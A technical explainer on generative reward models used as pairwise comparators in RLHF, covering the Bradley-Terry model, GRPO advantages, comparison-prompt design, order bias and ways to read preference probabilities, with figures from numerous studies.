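# Generative Reward Models as Pairwise Comparators: Design, Accuracy and Calibration Against Human Preferences

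## What a generative reward model is and what it is used for

A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses by generating text. Used as a pairwise comparator, it takes a request and two candidate responses, usually writes some reasoning about them, and ends with a verdict on which is better. Developers use these verdicts to train another language model, called the policy, to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. This training is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The older alternative in RLHF is the scalar reward model, which gives each response a single number and no text.

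### Why training needs a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more reward, so it needs a source of reward. A video game has a score and a maths exercise has a known answer, but a letter of condolence has neither. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define a reward for this task in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Having a person grade every attempt is impractical because training involves far more attempts than people have time to watch.

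"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes collecting a modest number of human judgments, fitting a model to predict them, and using that model to provide the reward. People compared two short video clips instead of scoring one, because in some domains they found comparisons easier to give. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

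*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the same idea to text when it built InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had labelled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Two labellers would therefore disagree on roughly one pair in four. Since there is often no single right answer, any model of such data has to predict how likely a labeller is to prefer one response over the other.

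### The Bradley-Terry model and the scalar reward model

The standard tool for this is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and that the chance of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

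The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response 1 scores 1.5 and response 2 scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that 73% of votes will go to response 1. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

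The model only approximates human preferences. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences. If it predicts that raters favour A over B and B over C, it must also predict that they favour A over C, and by a wider margin. The formula also implies that raters stop making mistakes once the gap between scores is large enough. Christiano and colleagues thought that unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, whatever the gap. Still, Lambert (2026) judges in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the approximation often works well in practice.

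A scalar reward model puts a neural network in the place of the hidden score. Developers take a pretrained language model and add a small output layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. For training they run both responses of a labelled pair through the network and minimise the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Over many pairs, training widens the score gaps that match the labels and narrows or reverses those that do not. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary. OpenAI's researchers set it by shifting the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0.

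### Judging by generating text

A generative reward model represents a preference through the ordinary output of a language model, a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with no added layer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, define a version whose input consists of an instruction, the request and the two responses, and whose training raises the probability of the letter, A or B, that matches the human label. Many comparators write a reasoning trace before the letter.

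*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained comparator generates a trace in which B first gets credit for more detail, then is faulted for naming three species when the user asked for two. The comparator chooses A. A scalar reward model would have produced only a score for each response, and nobody could have told from the two scores whether the miscount affected them.

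The main argument for the generative design is that it uses a pretrained language model's ability to follow instructions and reason in steps, while the scalar design uses neither. The readable reasons it produces are a side benefit. A generative model can also use more computation on a hard case by sampling several traces and combining their verdicts. Mahan and colleagues add the theoretical point that a comparator models the preference probability for a pair directly, so it does not have to assume that hidden scores exist.

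It is less clear whether this makes comparators more accurate. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward model benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues trained one model of each kind on the same human-labelled pairs and found that the generative one ranked responses much better.

### Judging one response, two or many

Some generative reward models are pointwise judges, which grade one response at a time instead of comparing responses. In a typical set-up, included in the reward model benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 10 and a script extracts it. If three attempts yield no readable number, the response gets a 5. Pointwise judging needs only one call per response and produces a score directly. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*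 that single grades may miss subtle differences between two responses, and that absolute grades are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

Pairwise judging puts the two responses side by side, so a small difference is more likely to decide the verdict. But comparing every pair takes many model calls, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and 64 make 2,016.

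Listwise judging shows the model all the responses at once and asks it to rank them. In RMGAP's version, the model ranks four responses, shuffled beforehand so that position does not favour any of them, and they receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from best to worst. The top response therefore earns one point more than the runner-up whether it is slightly better or far better. *EvoRS* (2026) classifies asking only for the best response as a special case of listwise judging.

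*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends pointwise models when each candidate needs its own score, and pairwise models when relative quality matters more than absolute scores. Reinforcement learning on open-ended text does not fit either case neatly, because human raters can judge relative quality but the algorithm needs a score for each candidate.

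### From a verdict to a number

The basic difficulty with using a comparator for training is that it outputs only a relation between two responses, such as "A is better than B", and not a value for A alone. Verdicts can even be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case no set of scores is consistent with all three. How much this matters depends on what the scores are used for.

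In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n responses to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) applied this to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. The share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% when a generative reward model picked among solutions written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. That model scored solutions one at a time, but a comparator could do the same job, because selection requires only a winner. A knockout tournament finds a winner in n − 1 comparisons, although if the verdicts are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the winner will depend on how the responses are paired.

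Reinforcement learning requires more, because it has to know how strongly to push each response up or down. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each request the policy samples a group of responses, 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments. Every response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

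$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its rewards. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Earlier practice relied on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. In GRPO the group average does that work, and this saves the memory the extra network would take up.

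In GRPO, a group of four responses with rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 has a mean reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 30, 20, 10 and 0 would give the same advantages. The advantages don't depend on the reward's zero point or unit, which is convenient when rewards are built from comparisons, since comparisons fix neither. They do depend on the relative spacing of rewards within the group, which a ranking alone does not determine.

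Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. If the rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference that may be pure noise moves the policy as much as a real difference in quality would. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. This removes the exaggeration, but it also gives less weight to hard problems that only one or two responses in the group solve, and those problems may be the most useful for training.

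So how verdicts are converted into rewards can help or harm training, even if every verdict is right. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when their generative model's lead in ranking largely disappeared once they used the probability of its verdict letter as the reward. They proposed counting wins instead, either against the other responses in the group or against a fixed set of reference responses.

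### Where the term comes from

The idea of replacing human raters with a language model predates the term "generative reward model". Mahan and colleagues trace it to Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 had a language model choose between responses according to a written list of principles, a "constitution", and trained a policy on those choices. This method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

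A year later, Zheng and colleagues published the prompts that most later comparators are based on. To evaluate chat assistants with human judges, they had built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Human votes were slow and expensive to gather, so they tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace the voters. Their pairwise prompt asks for a comparison and a short explanation, followed by the letter A, B, or C for a tie. Nobody was training models on the output at that stage. According to Lambert, the success of such judges in evaluation led many developers to use them instead of reward models to create preference data.

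The name "GenRM" dates from 2024, when two groups of researchers used it for different kinds of model. In August, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used it for a model that checks a single solution. The prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of the token "Yes". In October, Mahan and colleagues, at the company SynthLabs and Stanford University, used it for a model that compares two responses. Its prompts are based on the one from MT-Bench, and it is further trained on preference labels.

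Later authors often treat the two as the same. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, cites Zhang and colleagues for the score of a pairwise comparator, but their paper does not define one. This can mislead readers because whether a maths solution is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, while a preference between two letters of condolence is determined only by the votes of the people asked. A high score for a "GenRM" on the maths problems is therefore weak evidence that a comparator will predict those votes.

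## Writing the comparison prompt and choosing the form of the verdict

A comparison prompt specifies what a language model should compare, the standard it should use, and the form of its verdict. The MT-Bench prompt has all the usual parts.

### The parts of the prompt

Zheng and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the model to "act as an impartial judge" of two AI assistants. It should choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt gives no weights for these criteria, which leaves the model to choose when the more accurate response is the less creative one. They also tell the model to give a short explanation, to avoid favouring a response for its position, its length or its assistant's name, and to state its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. The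 user's request comes next, followed by the two responses, with lines marking the start and end of each response.

The brackets let the script find the verdict, since a bare "A" could occur anywhere in the explanation. The start and end lines keep the judge from mistaking part of one response for part of the other, or for an instruction. The explanation comes before the letter because a language model writes from left to right, so reasons written after the letter cannot change it.

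Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Response B is "Cooking time depends on the size of the egg, the altitude and the starting temperature. Most people boil eggs for four to twelve minutes. Eggs are also rich in protein." In a good reasoning trace, the judge would note that A gives a time the user can act on, while B gives a range that also covers hard-boiled eggs and adds an irrelevant remark about protein. The trace would end with A in double brackets, and the script would record a win for A. A weaker judge might well choose B because it is longer and has more of the "level of detail" listed in the criteria.

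How much the explanation helps depends on the model. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran judges with and without it on MT-Bench pairs where all human voters chose the same winner. Without an explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for evaluation, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, while GPT-4o's fell from 87.3% to 85.9%.

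The warnings against bias seem to do little. When Zheng and colleagues used their prompt, which includes the warnings, on pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 chose the first answer in 75% of cases. Part of the cause was the label "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, the same model chose the first answer in 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. The model dates from 2023 and the pairs were hard to separate, but the result shows that even the names in a template can affect verdicts.

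Adding three sample judgments to the prompt had more effect, raising the share of pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues still left the samples out of their standard prompt, because including them made each call about four times as expensive and because a consistent judge can still be wrong.

For conversations with several turns, the prompt can present each turn separately or show both conversations in full. When Zheng and colleagues put each turn in its own prompt, the judge had trouble finding the earlier response that a follow-up question referred to. Showing the full conversations one after the other and asking the judge to focus on the second question greatly reduced these errors.

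### Fixed criteria or a rubric for each request

The six MT-Bench criteria are the same for every request. Reusing them saves work, but creativity hardly matters for a question about boiling eggs, and no general list can include what a particular user asked for. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria written for one request.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a rubric from the request alone and another to go through the criteria one by one before giving a verdict. In one example, the user talks at length about real wars and then asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. The rubric's two hard rules are that the response must address thumb wars directly and consider both kinds of violence. Softer principles follow, such as a respectful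 tone. A judge without a rubric preferred a response about armed conflict, but that response fails the rubric's first rule.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also measured what a rubric adds when neither the model that writes it nor the judge has had special training. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. Almost half of the net gain came from a single benchmark that tests whether responses follow exact instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On HelpSteer3, which has human preference labels, it rose only from 70.3% to 71.4%, and on the ordinary chat pairs of RewardBench it fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. The comparison is not quite clean, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the judging, so the judge had a second model's help only when it used a rubric. A rubric therefore looks most useful for requests with explicit constraints that a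 judge can check, and these results give little sign that it brings a comparator closer to general human preferences.

A rubric written from the request alone has a further advantage in training, because it can be reused for every pair of responses to that request. The comparator then applies the same standard to all of them, and the rubric has to be written only once.

The order of the criteria in a prompt affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score stories and news summaries on several criteria at once, one text at a time, and varied only the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, the score on a criterion depended on its place in the list. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

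They also varied the order in which a prompt listed the possible scores and their descriptions. Switching from the usual order to an average over ten different orders changed the top response out of four on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and the data set. Some models were biased towards options at the start of the list and others towards those at the end. Telling the judge to ignore the order, an instruction much like the warnings in the MT-Bench prompt, left the bias at 99% of its former strength. Averaging over several orders worked better. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, while ten readings in the same order gave only 8%.

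These judges were pointwise, so the evidence about comparators is indirect. A comparator applies one list of criteria to both responses, so a shift that raises both equally would cancel out. But if earlier criteria get more weight, the order of the list could change the winner when one response is better on the first criterion and the other is better on the last. Shuffling the criteria between calls is an easy precaution.

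### With or without a reference answer

For a request with a correct answer, the prompt can include that answer. (A reference answer in this sense tells the judge what is right. It is not the same as a reference response, the fixed opponent against which some training methods compare each sample.)

Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 cases. One question asked for the total price of some books, which was $280. The answers were $115 and $295, and GPT-4 judged $295 correct, writing out a sum that does not add up to $295. It answered $280 when given the question separately.

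So the judge could solve the problem, but the responses it was shown misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution before judging reduced the failures to 6 of 20, but it still often copied the mistake from one of the responses. The best method was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the responses, and then to paste its solution into the prompt as the reference. That left 3 failures in 20. The sample is tiny, but the mechanism is plausible, and no human has to write the reference answers.

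A letter of condolence has no single correct answer. A sample letter in the prompt would probably bias the judge towards responses that resemble it, even though many good letters do not.

### Ties, grades and scores

The MT-Bench prompt lets the judge declare a tie on any pair. This option is useful because some pairs really are equal, and forcing a choice between them adds noise, which GRPO can then magnify. But a judge that can freely declare ties may do so on pairs it could have separated. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) is a compromise that forbids ties unless the responses are "truly indistinguishable". With this wording, GPT-5 declared a tie on only 3.9% of pairs. In the paper's main data set, 16.1% of pairs had equal reference scores, so the strict wording probably produces some winners where there is no real difference.

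The next choice is whether the verdict should be a letter, a graded preference, or a separate score for each response. A letter is easy to read and matches the most common kind of human label, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a large one. A graded preference adds the size of the difference. Separate scores also show whether either response is any good, which is useful if both are bad.

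The comparator in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* report (2025) combines these forms. It first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (response 1 is far superior) to 6 (response 2 is far superior). Because the six-point scale has no midpoint, the comparator must favor one response even when it gives both the same helpfulness score. NVIDIA uses the ranking to break such ties.

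For the egg example, the possible verdicts might look like this:

| Form of the verdict | Egg example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | A | No indication of how much better A is |
| Graded preference, 1 to 6 | 2 | No indication of whether either response is good |
| Helpfulness scores, 1 to 5 | 4 and 2 | No winner if the scores are equal |
| Scores and a ranking | 4 and 2, ranking 2 | The numbers can contradict each other |

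The scores and the ranking could contradict each other, as with scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 5, which favours the response with the lower score. Under NVIDIA's rule the scores would decide, because the ranking only counts when they are equal. Asking for more numbers also makes it more likely that the script cannot read the output, and NVIDIA heavily penalises format errors when training the comparator. The comparator sees both responses when it gives the helpfulness scores, so the same response might get a 4 next to a poor rival and a 3 next to an excellent one.

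### Comparing or scoring separately

All these choices apply only if the judge sees both responses at once. The alternative is pointwise judging, where the judge scores each response separately and the response with the higher score wins.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge MT-Bench answers in two ways, by comparing two answers and by scoring each one separately. They checked its verdicts against votes from people who were mostly graduate students. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 66% of the time when comparing and 60% when scoring, which produced more ties. When neither GPT-4 nor the human chose a tie, agreement was 85% for both methods.

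Wang, Zhang and Choi later tested three forms of judgment on the pairs with unanimous human votes. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting a tie as half right. Each figure is the best of four set-ups, which differed in whether the judge wrote an explanation and in how the researchers read its output.

| Judge | Scoring each response alone | Scoring both in one prompt | Naming the better one |
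|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 80.4 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 81.6 | 80.9 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o was better at comparing, and the three small models did worst when they had to name a winner outright. Scoring both responses in one prompt was the best or nearly the best form for every judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi think writing down two scores works as an intermediate reasoning step, which would support using a format like NVIDIA's. They ran the paired prompts in both orders, so the methods used equal numbers of calls.

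Very small models may be unable to either compare or score responses reliably. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the judge has to find the best of four responses and the labels are not human votes. The models found it 19.7% of the time by comparing and 17.3% by scoring, while random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One model found it only 1.7% of the time by comparing, which is so far below chance that it suggests unusable output more than poor judgment.

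The largest difference in favour of comparing comes from Landesberg. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses to requests from Chatbot Arena, once by giving each response its own score from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain from choosing the better response each method achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

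If random picks have an average quality of 0.60, perfect picks 0.70 and the judge's picks 0.62, the judge's picks recover 20% of the possible gain. Scoring responses separately recovered 21.1% of the possible gain, while comparing them recovered 61.2%.

Most of the difference came from ties. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it scored them separately, but called only 3.9% of pairs ties when it compared them. Of the pairs with equal scores, 3,662 had a winner in the reference labels. When comparing these pairs, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of them and reached an accuracy of 78.5%. So GPT-5 could often tell which response was better even when it had scored them equally.

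A finer scale would not necessarily reduce ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 scores available to it. On RewardBench, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's most likely scores for the two responses were equal in 17% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 9 and in 20% on a scale from 1 to 99.

The size of Landesberg's effect warrants caution for three reasons. The pairs include 500 easy controls, which set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one and raise the recovery figures. The reference labels are scores stored with an earlier data release, not fresh human votes, so the result does not establish that comparing predicts people's preferences better than scoring does. The two prompts also differ in their criteria, since only the scoring prompt mentions accuracy, while the comparison prompt mentions relevance.

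### How overall correlation hides poor choices

Developers often check a scoring judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole data set. In a test with 5,000 requests and four responses to each, Landesberg found that this correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5's scores, but only 0.27 among responses to the same request. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice, and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain.

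An invented example shows how this can happen. Two responses to an easy request have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard request have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives the first pair 0.8 and 0.9, and the second pair 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over all four responses is 0.95 because the judge scores both responses to the easy request higher than both responses to the hard one, but within each pair it prefers the worse response.

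In general, the score of response $i$ to request $x$ has two parts,

$$s_{x,i} = m_x + d_{x,i},$$

where $m_x$ is the average score of all responses to that request and $d_{x,i}$ is the response's distance from the average. Overall correlation rewards a judge for getting either part right. Best-of-n selection depends only on $d_{x,i}$, since $m_x$ is the same for every candidate. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between requests, in $m_x$, and only 19% between responses to the same request.

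Landesberg did not train a policy, but the same reasoning should apply to GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean removes $m_x$ entirely, so training would rely only on the judge's weaker ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt.

Ties make this worse. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74 instead of 0.90. In a sample of 500 requests, at least two responses shared GPT-5's top score 99% of the time.

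Easy cases can hide these problems. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. A comparator's verdict always concerns a single request, so predicting $m_x$ does not raise its score, but an average over many lopsided pairs can still hide poor performance on close ones.

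Better judges have fewer problems scoring responses separately. On a shared sample of 500 requests, the newer GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within a request, and its separate scores tied on 24.8% of pairs, compared with 55% to 61% for four other models. At least the part of comparison's advantage that comes from breaking ties may therefore shrink as judges improve.

It is also uncertain whether the advantage extends from pairs to larger groups. In one of Landesberg's tests with four responses per request, counting wins in pairwise comparisons recovered 51.3% of the possible gain, while scoring each response separately recovered 20.7%. However, almost none of the 3,741 requests had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test that included all six, comparing did worse than scoring. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 100 requests, comparing recovered 12.3% and scoring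 recovered 26.2%. With GPT-5 and 40 requests, comparing recovered 68.6% and scoring recovered 79.8%, and comparing used about twice as many tokens.

These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores were so much better here than in the main test that the two tests must differ in some other way as well. The design may have put comparing at a disadvantage, because six calls for six pairs meant that each pair appeared in only one order. Any order bias therefore directly affected the count of wins.

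## Reading a verdict: both orders, repeated votes and token probabilities

A comparator has order bias if the position of a response affects its chance of winning. To measure it, a developer runs every pair in both orders, then computes the accuracy in each order and the share of pairs for which the comparator picks the same response both times. When it does pick the same response, its verdict changes from A to B or from B to A, because the responses have swapped positions.

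### Measuring order bias

Average accuracy can hide order bias completely. Suppose three comparators judge the same 100 pairs. Comparator X is right in both orders on 75 pairs and wrong in both orders on 25. Comparator Y is right in both orders on 50 pairs and picks the first response on the other 50. Comparator Z is also right in both orders on 50 pairs, but picks the first response on 25 of the others and the second on the remaining 25.

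| Comparator | Accuracy, better response first | Accuracy, better response second | Average | Verdicts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Y | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Z | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Comparing the two orders exposes Y but not Z, whose biases cancel out. To see why, let $c$ be the share of pairs on which a comparator is right in both orders, $f$ the share on which it picks the first response both times, and $s$ the share on which it picks the second response both times. If there are no ties,

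$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{better first}} = c + f, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{better second}} = c + s, \qquad \text{average} = c + \frac{f+s}{2}.$$

The gap between the two accuracies is $f - s$, while the share of verdicts that change is $f + s$. The gap is therefore only a lower limit on the share of verdicts that depend on the order.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found that response order greatly affected the accuracy of RRM-7B, an open comparator with 7 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. On PPE-IFEval, where a program can check which response followed the instructions, its accuracy was 29.6% in one fixed order and 75.8% in the reverse order, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed between the two. With the order mixed at random, accuracy was 51.0%, which looks like guessing. A developer who had tested only the favourable order would have thought the comparator was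 fairly good.

Stronger models have the problem too. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 250 pairs of mathematical proofs written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The labels reflect correctness, not human votes. Claude Opus 4.5 found the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% of the time when it came second. It picked the same proof in both orders on 64.9% of pairs and the correct proof in both orders on 59.8%. By subtraction, it picked the wrong proof in both orders on 5.1% of pairs, whichever proof came first on 25.2%, and whichever came second on 9.9%.

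DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs, scored 94.9% and 9.8% in the two orders, so it mostly picked the first proof. Selene-1-70B, a model trained as a judge, was more consistent than Claude Opus 4.5: 78.4% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. But by the same subtraction, it was wrong in both orders on 34.0% of pairs.

The bias tends to be worse on difficult pairs, as one would expect if position matters most when the comparator has little else to go on. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on two sets of pairs. On JudgeBench, a hard benchmark with labels based on correct answers, the models changed 32% to 50% of their verdicts after a swap. On MT-Bench pairs the range was 17% to 38%, and all four models changed their verdicts less often than on JudgeBench.

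The same model's bias can also change direction between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the first response won most of the repeated trials on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model judged news summaries, and 329 of its verdicts depended on the order. In 273 of these cases it picked the summary shown second both times, and in 27 it picked the one shown first. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position more strongly, in 794 of 908 such cases, and favored the first in one. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

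Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Shaik and colleagues ruled this out for their models, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. When they repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 of them. Models that run on a provider's servers are less predictable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 2.9% of one judge's verdicts changed between identical runs, even though the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. For such a judge, a change rate of 3% after a swap would not be evidence of order bias.

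### Random order, averaging and discarding

The remedy that needs the least compute is to choose the order of each pair at random. This takes one call per pair and stops position bias from systematically favouring one policy or one source of responses. It does not make any single verdict more reliable, because the randomly chosen order still decides the close pairs.

The second remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. A response gets 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both. Xu, Liu and colleagues compute rewards this way when they train a policy with GRPO, comparing each sampled response with a reference response. The third remedy is to ask in both orders but discard every pair on which the verdicts conflict. They use it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and can do without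 some of the pairs.

Claude Opus 4.5's results on the proofs show what each remedy would achieve, if a tie counts as half right:

| Remedy | Calls per pair | Pairs kept | Expected accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 100% | 77.4% |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 100% | 77.4% |
| Both orders, conflicts discarded | 2 | 64.9% | 92.1% |

Averaging two verdict letters does not raise expected accuracy. When the verdicts conflict, it gives a steady 0.5 instead of a random 0 or 1. This is still useful in training because GRPO would treat the random score as a real difference in quality, and avoiding that takes only two calls.

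Discarding looks much better in the table, but its results depend on how accurate the comparator's stable verdicts are. Selene would keep 78.4% of the proof pairs and be right on just 57% of them, because most of its errors stay the same when the order is swapped. For the four models that Shaik and colleagues tested, the first verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the stable JudgeBench pairs and on 47% to 51% of the others. The discarded verdicts were therefore about as accurate as guesses, but many of the remaining ones were also wrong. Discarding also removes mostly close pairs, so the policy gets fewer examples of fine distinctions.

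Some benchmarks score just as strictly, counting a pair as right only if the comparator is right in both orders. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 78.6% to 69.7% on RewardBench. Under strict scoring, independent coin tosses would score only 25% and a comparator that always picked the first response would score zero, so strict and ordinary accuracies are not comparable.

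Asking twice doubles the computation, and the second call adds nothing when the verdict stays the same. To predict from the first call which verdicts would change when the order was swapped, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations just before the verdict. Given one pair whose verdict changed and one whose verdict did not, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the first 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Using the margin between the two verdict letters instead gave only 52% to 74%. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not test how many calls it would save. A more lasting solution is to train the comparator with shuffled orders, which left Xu, Liu and colleagues' own comparator with gaps of less than two points.

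### Four ways to get a preference probability

A one-letter verdict does not show how close the decision was. Four common methods turn the comparator's output into a preference probability, and I illustrate each with the boiled-egg request and invented numbers. Response 1 is the short answer that recommends six minutes, and response 2 is the long answer with the remark about protein.

**Token probabilities.** At the point where the comparator writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The preference probability is

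$$p = \frac{q_1}{q_1 + q_2},$$

where $q_1$ is the total probability of all tokens that name response 1 as the winner, and $q_2$ is the same for response 2. The totals matter because "A" with a space in front and "A" without one are often separate tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the equivalent formula for a judge that answers yes or no. If the prompt allows ties, half of the probability of a tie can go to each response.

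Suppose response 1 comes first, and the letter A has probability 0.72 and B has 0.18, with the rest on other tokens. Then $p = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80$. After the swap, response 1 is B, and if B now has 0.54 and A has 0.36, $p$ is 0.60. The average over both orders is 0.70.

Reading token probabilities takes little compute and gives a fine-grained number, but the developer has to read them at the right token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined reading the first token without letting the judge write anything. If allowed to write, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the forced reading mostly favored whichever response came first. Its preferred response changed 89.7% of the time when the order was swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer normally. Accuracy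 changed little in most of their tests, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

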